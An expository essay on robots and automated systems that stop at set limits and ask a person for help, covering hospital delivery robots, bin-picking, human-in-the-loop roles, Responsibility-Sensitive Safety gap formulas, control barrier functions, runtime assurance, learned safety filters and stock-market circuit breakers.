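# Machines that stop at set limits and ask a human for help

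## What stopping at a limit and asking means

Some robots and other autonomous machines act alone within explicit limits. When they reach a limit, they pause and hand the decision to a person. Engineers have tried this on factory arms and hospital carts, and one researcher has proposed something similar for software that learns from data.

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines and laboratory samples between wards. It may use the corridors on its stored map, it must stay at least a metre from people, and it calls a porter when something blocks its way or its software cannot choose a route. These rules set the robot's *operating boundary*, the explicit line between conditions in which it may act alone and those in which it must stop or ask. The *safety envelope* is the set of states or actions inside that line, which for this robot means every combination of place, speed and distance from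 people that the rules allow.

Now someone leaves a bed across the corridor. For ten seconds the robot's sensors find no free path. This is the *trigger*, the measured condition that makes the robot stop or ask. The robot pulls in to the wall and brakes, which puts it in a *safe state*, where it can wait without adding to the danger. It then sends the porter a *help request* with a picture of the bed and a question. After a glance at the picture, the porter may reply with a choice, such as taking the east corridor, and the robot keeps driving itself. Or the porter may take the controls and steer round the bed, which requires a live view good enough to drive by. This transfer of control from machine to person is a *handover*.

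Designers must also decide what makes the robot ask for help and what it does if nobody answers. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) sets out options for both. The trigger can be an event, such as losing sensor data or failing to find a motion plan, or a running measurement that crosses a threshold chosen by experiment. If nobody answers, the robot can wait, ask again, turn to another task, or treat the decision as approved or declined after a set time. Treating silence as approval seems a poor choice for the delivery robot, since it would then go ahead whenever the porter was too busy to answer.

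Real hospital robots come close to the example. Fraunhofer IML's *A Game-Changer for Hospital Logistics* describes RemRob, a transport robot that carried infusion pumps, drugs and files at a hospital in Münster in a pilot phase that ended in November 2023. When RemRob met an obstacle it could not get past, it sent an error report to a control station. An operator wearing smart glasses took control over a 5G link, steered it past the obstacle, and let it continue on its own. Fraunhofer IML reports successful first journeys on one ward but does not say how often the robot called for help. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out that even a robot that travels independently may need staff to load it, confirm receipt or recover a failed mission.

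### Why a person cannot approve every step

A simpler arrangement would have a person approve everything the machine does. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, explains why that fails for machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such software needs human oversight because it can go wrong when its surroundings change, since it does not detect the change, and because an opponent can craft inputs, known as adversarial examples, that it misclassifies. But organisations use these systems largely because they run orders of magnitude faster than people, often cost less, and react in real time. Waiting for a person to approve each decision would remove most of that advantage. Manheim adds that anyone content to work at human speed has little reason to use AI and could automate a menu of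 predefined choices instead.

Manheim builds on Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, who makes a harsher version of the objection. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig judged that keeping humans in the loop is "of little and declining benefit", partly because of speed. *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), a Breaking Defense article drawing on an interview with him, gives the other part of his reason. Missile crews and ship captains see the enemy through radar, sonar and satellite data that computers have already merged, so the person with the final say is not an independent check on the computer. In the article's example, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer mistook a British jet for a hostile contact, the operator did not override the decision to fire in time, and both of the jet's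 crewmen died.

Danzig objects that the person is too slow and sees only what the machine supplies. Manheim's proposal mainly addresses the problem of speed. He considers three kinds of limit: limits that designers can prove safe, fixed rules of thumb, and a *dynamic safety envelope*, whose limits change with circumstances at a pace humans can follow. For the third kind, he would bring in a person when the system detects unusual behaviour.

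His example is software that bans accounts run by propaganda bots and keeps learning from live data. An attacker could feed it messages designed to make it ban accounts the attacker chooses. A statistical test for sudden shifts in the data could detect the change in the bots' behaviour, and the software could then stop and wait for review, or leave the suspect data out of its training until someone has checked it. The reviewer does not have to keep pace with the bans and has time to compare the shift with other data sources to see whether it is part of a broader change.

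That extra time also partly answers the second complaint, but only if the person uses it to get information that doesn't come from the machine. For example, a porter could walk down the corridor and look instead of relying on the robot's camera. Manheim called the idea essentially a stop-gap and knew of no existing system of this class.

### Approving, watching and answering calls

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different jobs. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions for weapons. A robot with a human *in the loop* can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, while one with a human *on the loop* acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. European civilian guidelines use similar words more loosely. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin,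 defines "in the loop" as a human being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which the firm notes is in many cases neither possible nor necessarily desirable.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop these labels, because a person's place depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, because the driver steers, but on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance, which the driver only monitors. Breaking Defense has the same problem when it calls the Patriot operator "in the loop", though the operator's part was to override an automated decision. The objection is a good one, but specifying the process largely answers it. Below, the process is a single action by the machine, such as one movement along the corridor, and the roles differ in what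 the person does about each action.

A person in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. How useful that approval is depends on how well the person understands the action, and they may understand very little. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. Its operators had to confirm its actions, but patients still suffered severe radiation burns, while the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible.

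A person on the loop watches while the machine acts and steps in when it seems necessary. This doesn't slow the machine, but the watcher must stay alert and decide when to intervene. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that people grow bored watching systems that mostly run themselves, and that many systems act too fast for anyone to challenge them. Watchers also differ in what they react to. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot as it explored an area waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress, while experts gave it more time and intervened when they noticed inefficiencies or failures.

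A person *on call* does neither job. He or she does not watch continuously and acts only when the machine asks.

An early robot of this kind was RoboSAM, which Satyandra Gupta and his students at the University of Maryland presented in 2015. It did bin picking, which means finding one part among many in a bin, lifting it out, and setting it down in a specified position. University of Maryland's *Less mess, more versatility* (2015) describes how the robot asked for help. Before starting, it estimated its probability of success. If it was unsure, perhaps because the part was buried, it took pictures and called a person at another site. That person suggested what to do, such as stirring the contents of the bin, and the robot tried again, so by the definitions above this was advice rather than a handover.

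The trigger was a number. Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*, describe a confidence measure for how well the robot had recognised a part and estimated its position and orientation. Depending on that measure, the robot either went ahead or called the operator. The robot therefore asked before it moved its arm, and Gupta's case for the method rests on this timing. In Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015), he explains that a robot reaching for a part that has shifted may push it further away, jam the equipment and shut down a whole production line. A short call costs far less than restarting the line, he argues, and one remote operator can serve several robots. He offers no figures there for either claim. (His article uses "human-in-the-loop"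 for a person who actively monitors the robot, which is the role called "on the loop" here.)

IEEE Spectrum's *We Need Robots That Are Smart Enough to Ask for Help*, reporting on the same work, adds that a useful robot can enter service sooner if a person handles the tasks it can't yet do reliably. Engineers can make a robot reliable on 90, 95 or even 99 percent of its tasks, but getting it to do the rest may be as hard as all the earlier work combined.

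A human who is only on call is not watching for mistakes that the machine itself misses. Sidaoui and colleagues think this serious enough to combine two roles. Their robot asks for help when its confidence drops, and a supervisor may also intervene unasked. They report that on a jigsaw-puzzle task, this combination did better than either full autonomy or help given only at the robot's request. One puzzle task is thin evidence about hospitals, but it does suggest that a machine can fail to ask for help when help would be useful.

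### The argument in six premises

The case for putting a person on call rests on six claims, and the delivery robot needs all of them.

1. *The boundary keeps out the harmful cases.* Nobody checks what the robot does inside its limits, so everything the limits allow has to be acceptable. A one-metre rule is little use if a patient can stumble into the robot's path faster than the robot can brake.

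2. *The machine notices in time that it has reached the boundary.* Sidaoui and colleagues mention lidar, a laser rangefinder, failing to detect a transparent obstacle. A robot heading for a glass door may have a perfectly good rule about obstacles and no trigger.

3. *The machine can wait safely.* Beside a corridor wall it usually can. In a lift it may not: a nurse in Tacoma told Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that a delivery robot called Moxi had wedged her colleague into a corner, where she stayed until the robot got off. An airliner in flight cannot stop at all.

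4. *The person asked decides better than the machine would.* Breaking Defense recounts the crash of Air France 447, in which a minor sensor fault made the autopilot switch off and return the aircraft to manual control. The junior pilot apparently panicked and pulled up until it stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The automation had given way to a human being, as the design requires, and he did worse than the computerised safety overrides would have done had they stayed in place.

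5. *Requests are few enough for people to answer them.* A nurse at another hospital in the Tacoma group told Proof News that Moxi called for help at lift buttons and eventually needed a handler to go round with it. Both hospitals gave the robot up. These are a few nurses' accounts, and the maker counts over 1.3 million completed tasks across its fleet, but a robot with a permanent escort has lost the point of having a person on call.

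6. *The machine neither works around the boundary nor stops asking.* RemRob's developers train it on data from its operators' interventions so that it will need less help over time. That is desirable if the robot has learned to handle the obstacle. It would be dangerous if training had merely taught it to edge past beds slowly enough that the ten-second trigger never fired.

If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows from a little algebra. Let *p* be the share of decisions that set off a trigger, *m* the rate at which the machine would cause harm in those cases if it carried on alone, and *h* the rate at which harm follows when a person decides. Premises 1, 2 and 6 confine the danger to the share *p*, since the machine does nothing harmful inside the boundary and does not cross it unnoticed. By premises 3 and 5, waiting adds no harm and an answer comes. Asking therefore lowers the overall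 rate of harm from *pm* to *ph*, since *h* is smaller than *m* by premise 4. It also takes less human work than approving every decision. If the robot made 1,000 decisions a day and each took a porter 30 seconds to approve, approving them all would take more than eight hours. If only one decision in a hundred set off a trigger, the porter would need five minutes.

The resulting machine is safer than it would be if left to itself, and nearly as fast. It can still do harm, because *h* is not zero. Tightening the boundary makes the first premise easier to satisfy but the fifth harder, because the machine calls for help more often. If the first, second or sixth premise is false, the machine does damage while nobody is watching, whereas a failure of the third, fourth or fifth comes after it has stopped or asked, when someone at least has a chance of knowing that something is wrong. The following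 sections take the premises in order, beginning with boundaries that designers can prove safe.

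## Limits that can be proved safe

The first premise is most likely to hold where designers can write down exactly how the machine and the things around it move. Manheim's example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017. Under RSS, a car may use any driving software, even software whose safety nobody understands well, as long as the car stays within set limits on its position and speed relative to other cars. Manheim adds that such limits are possible only where the dynamics are fully known.

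Mobileye wanted a proof partly because test driving could not show that a self-driving car was safe enough. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and judged that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that through test driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

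RSS aims for a car that never *causes* an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it. RSS is built from five ordinary rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. This is a real concession for premise 1, because the limits rule out collisions for which the machine would be to blame, but people can still get hurt within them.

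### How far behind is far enough

The rule about hitting someone from behind turns into a formula. Two cars drive the same way along one lane. The rear car has speed *v* and the front car has speed *w*. The other quantities are:

- *ρ*, the response time between the front car's braking and the rear car's braking;
- *a*, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b*, the least braking the rear car will then apply;
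- *B*, the hardest braking the front car might apply.

In the worst case the front car brakes at *B* until it stops, which takes a distance of *w*²/(2*B*). The rear car happens to be speeding up. During the response time it covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then brakes at *b* and covers another (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) before it stops. The gap at the start must be at least the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

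*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

If this comes out negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car travels 21 m while responding and 60.5 m while braking, or 81.5 m in all. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is 56.5 m. If the rear car's minimum braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to about 36 m.

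Driver-assistance systems often use a cruder limit. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) mentions a two-second gap, which is 40 m at this speed. That is too short for the car with weak brakes and slightly longer than necessary for the other.

RSS also sets a rule for what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too short. For the first *ρ* seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still and the gap is too short, it must not set off.

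The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over time. It starts from a moment when the gap is safe, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. When the gap becomes too short, the car makes the required response and, by the calculation above, either recovers a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. The same argument then applies from that point. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the reasoning by machine. It formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that no collisions occur along the lane. It then carries the proof over to Python code that can run in simulation.

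The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *B* and never moves backwards. It also assumes that the rear car responds within *ρ*, keeps its acceleration below *a*, can always brake at *b*, and knows the gap and both speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that if the front car brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. In the example, a front car that braked at 10 m/s² would stop in 20 m instead of 25, and a follower at exactly 56.5 m could hit it. Designers could protect against this by letting *B* be infinite, treating every car ahead as if it were already stationary. The gap would then be 81.5 m, and the Mobileye team thinks traffic could not flow normally with gaps that large. The team wants regulators to choose the values.

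The original proof is valid, but it also assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*. Koopman and colleagues noticed that this leaves out a case drivers will meet, in which the follower has the better brakes. Suppose the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with everything else as before. The formula gives a gap of 1.25 m, just enough to put the follower's stopping point behind the front car's. But the follower closes by 7.5 m before the two speeds match, so it would crash while braking. Their small correction to the formula covers this case and gives a gap of 7.5 m.

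### The formula on real roads

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the braking figures in advance. They depend on the road surface, the slope, the curve, the tyres, worn or overheated brakes, and whether the car has just gone through a puddle. For two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response time, Koopman and colleagues calculated a gap of about 40 m if both had good grip, and 727 m if the follower was on ice and the front car on a good surface. A car that always kept the larger gap would be intolerable on a dry summer motorway. Even a large gap might fail in a steep icy valley, where the front car could slide down one side, up the other, and back into its follower. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, supported this research and employed one of its authors, so RSS's own backers concede these difficulties.

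Engineers can divide a car's operational design domain, the stated conditions it was designed for, into many small regions. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and another a hill with patches of ice. For each region, they prove that a certain gap between cars is safe even under the worst conditions in that region. The car can then follow others more closely in regions where a shorter gap is safe. The proof holds as long as the software correctly identifies the car's region, which it estimates from evidence such as near-freezing air ahead of a bridge.

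This seems the right way to recover usefulness, but it makes the first premise depend on the second. The limit for dry roads is harmless only if the car detects in time that the road is no longer dry.

Sensing raises a similar problem, since the formula takes the gap and the speeds as given. Koopman and colleagues point out that with noisy sensors there is always some chance of a run of bad readings long enough to cause a crash. To reduce this risk, Mobileye's design has at least two independent subsystems detect every object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that this cuts the data needed for validation from a billion hours to about 100,000. Such savings come from multiplying probabilities. If two subsystems each missed a car once in 32,000 hours, and their misses were independent, both would miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Thick fog could easily break that independence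 by impairing both subsystems at once.

RSS includes a proof that there would be no accidents if everyone obeyed its rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to obey them at all times, but still uses the rules to decide who was responsible for a crash. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) likewise applies them from the viewpoint of a single car, because that car does not control the others.

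### Filters that correct each action

RSS is about cars in lanes. A more general tool is the safety filter, which checks each action the machine's main software proposes and replaces any that would take the machine outside the safety envelope. Many filters use a *control barrier function*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) set out the theory in *Control Barrier Functions*.

The hospital robot must stay at least a metre from people. The designer first picks a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Here *h*(*x*) can be the distance to the nearest person minus one metre. (This *h* is unrelated to the rate of harm in the previous section.) The safe set is all the states where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

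The designer then limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

Here *α* is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. A simple choice is half of *h* per second. If the robot is heading straight for someone standing still, *h* falls at the robot's own speed, so the robot may go no faster than half of *h*. Four metres away, *h* is 3 and the robot may move at up to 1.5 m/s. Two metres away the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at one metre the robot must stop. Some older versions of the theory did not let *h* fall at all, which would have stopped the robot from approaching anyone, even from far away.

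The last step is the correction, in which the filter picks, from all the actions that satisfy the condition, the one closest to what the main software proposed. It does this by minimising the squared difference between the two. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly enough to repeat at every moment. Two metres from a person, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 m/s unchanged and reduces one of 1.2 m/s to 0.5 m/s.

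Ames and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, a machine that starts in the safe set and obeys the condition stays there. The condition also helps if noise or an error in the model pushes the machine out of the set. If the robot is 0.8 m from someone, *h* is −0.2 and the condition requires *h* to rise by at least 0.1 m/s, so the robot backs away.

The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but real machines need room to brake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The safe set must therefore be smaller than the set of states that satisfy the rule now, and contain only states from which the machine can keep satisfying it. For a car at distance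 *d* from the wall with a braking deceleration of *b*, the top safe speed is √(2*bd*). RSS rests on the same idea. Any useful operating boundary must too, so it has to be set far enough before the point of harm that the machine can still stop in time.

### A simple controller in reserve

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

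Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*. A main controller, which may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. When the main controller is about to take the machine out of the safe set, a backup controller intervenes. In the version called the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control completely to a simple backup that engineers have verified. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows that RSS fits this pattern. The self-driving software is the main controller and firm braking is the backup. The monitor switches to braking when the gap is about to become too short, and switches back once the gap is comfortably restored.

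Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. This gets no harder as the main controller grows more complicated, and they don't have to repeat it when someone updates that controller. If a machine runs on a neural network, this may be the only practical way to guarantee its safety. Hobbs and colleagues warn, though, that the guarantee is for a mathematical model of the machine and doesn't hold if the real machine differs significantly from the model.

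*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a barrier-function filter on a modified F-16. Working out the full safe set for an aircraft is too hard, so the software keeps simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, and checks whether the jet could begin it now and stay within its limits throughout. The closer the simulated turn comes to breaking a limit, the more weight the software gives to the backup and the less to the pilot. In five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, leave the permitted airspace, and exceed a g-force limit.

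The jet completed all 14 test points and never crossed the altitude limits or the airspace boundary. But it exceeded the g-limit by fractions of a g, because the engineers had capped the commanded force instead of the actual force and had used a simplified model of how the jet responds. When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down slightly, and near the floor the filter intervened earlier than necessary. This is good evidence that a proof about a crude model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind, can hold for a real aircraft with some loss of margin. Fourteen tests are too few to show how often the method would fail, and they were conducted by its inventors, one of whom runs a company that develops such systems.

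### Where a request for help fits

None of these systems asks a human for help. The ground-collision system saved a pilot who could not have answered, and the newer filter overrode a pilot who was disagreeing with it. When a filter works, the machine is already safe by the time a person could reply, so the person's job is to get it moving again or to settle a question that the limits do not cover. The papers on filters do not propose help requests, but their results suggest these two uses for them.

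One time to ask for help is when the machine gets stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter can keep a machine safe and still prevent it from reaching its goal. The machine may settle at an unwanted resting point, and some of these points are stable, so it drifts back after a nudge. If the hospital robot stopped in front of the bed in the corridor, its planner would keep proposing to go forward and the filter would keep setting the speed to zero. The robot could stand there all night without breaking a rule. A sensible trigger would be a large difference between the proposed and permitted actions that lasts for ten seconds. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies both unwanted resting points and the endless loops that filters can produce. A robot in a loop may shuttle back and forth without reaching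 its goal, so the trigger should probably measure progress towards the goal as well.

A filter can also run out of permitted actions. If someone walks briskly towards a robot that has its back to a wall, the condition on *h* requires it to retreat, but the wall prevents it. Asking for help at that moment is useless. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate beforehand, for machines with linear dynamics, the region in which the machine can meet the safety condition within the limits of its motors. A designer could have the machine ask for help as it nears the edge of that region, while there is still time for an answer.

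A third possibility is to require a person's approval before the backup gives back control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that give control back as soon as the machine is safe from "latched" ones, which stay with the backup until some release condition holds. That condition could be the person's approval. This would suit a delivery robot, which can wait by the wall, much better than a fighter jet.

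### Hazards that depend on meaning

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that the limits described so far, on positions, speeds and forces, are no longer enough, because companies are now building robots meant to do almost any household task. Such a robot should keep peanuts away from a guest with an allergy, cut up blueberries before giving them to a one-year-old, and never drape a blanket over a heater. When asked to clean the kitchen, it should avoid mixing bleach and ammonia without having to be told.

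The argument applies directly to barrier functions, because proving a machine safe requires a function *h* of its state that is negative exactly when the state is harmful. But the same bowl of peanuts, in the same place and moving at the same speed, is harmless to one guest and may kill another, so position and speed can't distinguish the two cases. The designer could add variables for peanut allergy, the child's age and whether the heater is on, but Sinha and colleagues hold that the list has no practical end. They add that even defining a state space for such facts, and how they change over time, is extremely hard. In their view, hazards lie on a spectrum, and those that are harder to limit formally depend more on context and take longer to cause harm.

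This position paper reports no experiments, but its central point is hard to dispute for a robot that does everything, though weaker for a robot that does one thing. Designers can list what the machine may do and have it refer everything else to a person, so they don't need to list every hazard. If the hospital robot may only carry sealed medicines between named wards along stored corridors, its designers don't need to consider hazards such as peanuts.

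However, the same approach works badly in a home. If the list of permitted tasks is short, a general-purpose robot will keep asking for permission, and Sinha and colleagues warn that too much deferral can overwhelm the people who have to answer. If the list is long enough to be useful, it will include a task such as "bring the guests a snack", which again allows serving peanuts. So premise 1 can hold by construction for narrow machines, but for general ones it is in tension with premise 5, that requests must be few.

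### Learned safety filters

If designers cannot write the function *h* by hand, a machine may be able to learn it from examples. Much of the work on safety filters in 2025 and 2026 takes this approach, and some of it deals with motion too complicated to calculate exactly. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes learned filters that kept a four-legged robot upright while people pulled hard on it. The robot's state has 36 dimensions, far too many for the classical methods. The filters learn through a game against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail.

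*FAITH* (2026) applies a learned filter to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. After a light push, the robot recovered its balance without touching boxes that marked a protected area. When the filter finds no safe action, it looks for the one with the least predicted harm. *FAITH* acknowledges that learning errors and approximations prevent a formal guarantee, and that the trials on the physical robot were demonstrations without failure statistics.

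Other filters guard against hazards that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling. They use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how each action will change them. As *AnySafe* (2025) explains, the filter learns a score for how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid, and a fallback behaviour that steers away from that failure. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter of this kind prevented a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, but also from lifting the bag. The paper attributes this to the abrupt switch to the fallback and proposes a way to train the score so that the filter can make small corrections instead.

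A filter can also be too cautious because compression has discarded information it needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe state and an unsafe one are compressed to the same numbers, the filter must treat them alike, and will either block a harmless action or let a harmful one through. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate network for compressing safety-relevant information confused the fewest states, blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

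*AnySafe* lets a user add a new forbidden situation while the robot is running by giving it an image of what to avoid, with no need for equations. This is progress on preventing spills, but it does not yet solve the problem of peanut allergies, because somebody still has to think of the hazard and a photograph of a bowl of peanuts does not show who is allergic.

Learning can also make a safety guarantee probabilistic. *CrossSafe* (2026), which aims at one learned filter for several robot bodies, cites research that bounds such filters' errors with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to control how often a prediction is wrong. The guarantee holds only while the robot meets situations like those in the examples. Suppose the bound allowed one harmful action in a thousand. The hospital robot from the first section, which made 1,000 decisions a day and asked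 about ten of them, could then take about one harmful action a day without a human checking it.

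## Fixed limits and limits that change with circumstances

Nobody can write equations for everything that may happen in a town's traffic, on a mountainside or in a stock market, so designers of systems that work there set the operating boundary by judgement. Manheim calls this "Heuristic Limited Scope" and thinks it gives far less assurance than a proof, because the limit has no connection with the dynamics of the system it is meant to contain. Premise 1, that the boundary keeps out the harmful cases, then depends on how good the designers' judgement was.

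### Three fixed limits

An automated vehicle's fixed limit is its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which engineers designed the system to work. These conditions include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, 2022) quotes the definition in SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. The domain is unlimited only at the top level.

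*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) makes the definition more exact. The *operational domain* covers all the terrain, roads, weather and traffic in which vehicles travel. The design domain is a subset that engineers specify with statements about its attributes. For a town shuttle, the statements might be that the speed limit is at most 50 km/h, it is daylight, and there is no snow on the road. The shuttle is inside its design domain when every statement is true.

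Such a specification does not cover how the shuttle behaves in conditions outside it. The shuttle might cope well with light snow, but its engineers have not shown that it does, so it needs a driver or a safe way to stop when snow begins to settle. Conditions that nobody listed are a harder problem. If the specification does not mention smoke, a road covered in smoke from a burning field counts as inside the domain. Heyn notes that the standard leaves much room for interpretation, including how engineers should argue that a domain is complete.

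A design domain can also include conditions about people. *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022) considers vehicles for passengers who would normally need a companion. It suggests limits on who may ride alone, such as a minimum age, and says the domain might require a human assistant to be available within a set distance. Under that rule, a vehicle with no assistant to answer its calls would be outside its domain.

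*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) lists limits for drones such as a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from home, a battery reserve, and *geofences*, which are lines on a map that a drone must stay inside or outside. A geofence is drawn for dangers that stay in one place, so it keeps a drone away from an airport but not from a rescue helicopter that flies into the permitted area.

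The battery reserve a drone needs to get home depends on the distance and the wind. Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes at 10 m/s and must turn back when 20% of its charge, or 8 minutes of flight, remains. From 3 km away in still air, it gets home in 5 minutes. Against a headwind of 5 m/s, it needs 10 minutes and runs out of power on the way. A reserve large enough for the worst wind would leave much of the battery unused on calm days.

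Manheim's example of a fixed limit is the market *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts trading when prices move by more than a set amount. According to an MIT Sloan article on research into these halts, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading across the US stock market for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another pause, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The rule applies whatever the reason for the fall. The rationale is that a fall that large is probably panic, or that a pause does little harm if the fall is a sensible response to news. Manheim points out that trading algorithms can still start a price movement to draw other traders into it, so a lot can go wrong without triggering a halt.

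### What traders do as a halt approaches

China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major Chinese shares, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe what followed. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, it reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second came at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

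Critics argue that the circuit breaker drew the market towards the halt, which economists call the *magnet effect*, though prices might have fallen that week anyway. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen, and the 2017 version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang) explains the mechanism in detail.

The model has two investors who disagree about a company's prospects. The optimist borrows to buy more of its shares, while the pessimist holds less. Nobody can sell during a halt, so bad news could ruin an investor who has borrowed money. The optimist therefore has to repay all debt by the time the halt begins, which leaves the pessimist to set the price. As a halt becomes more likely, the optimist starts selling early to reduce the debt, which pushes the price down further and makes a halt more likely still, even if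 neither investor panics. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the limit and grows as the price approaches it.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in trading data from 2013 to 2020 for S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index. As the market neared the threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This method is useful because it doesn't depend on the few days when the US market halted. However, markets are also turbulent after large falls for reasons unrelated to halts, so this correlation alone can't establish the cause.

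Jian and colleagues had a better comparison. They compared second-by-second Chinese futures data from the days with the circuit breaker to data from an earlier period without one, when the index also moved far enough to have caused a halt. With the rule in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the limit. Without it, the distance to the same level made no significant difference. Demand for quick trades rose before the halts, but the supply of offers to meet it did not. This evidence is limited because the rule lasted only four trading days, and both days with halts fell in the same week, when investors were anxious.

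The two studies also differ on volatility, which Jian and colleagues found stable near the limit. The difference may arise partly because that team removed jumps from its measure of volatility and counted them separately.

Other evidence is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reported no consensus on whether limits attract prices or calm trading, and cited a study of US Treasury bond futures that found that prices tended to reverse instead. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Price movements accelerated before the limit, but in most cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable. A magnet effect seems likely for some market-wide halts, and China's is the best candidate, but not all limits produce one.

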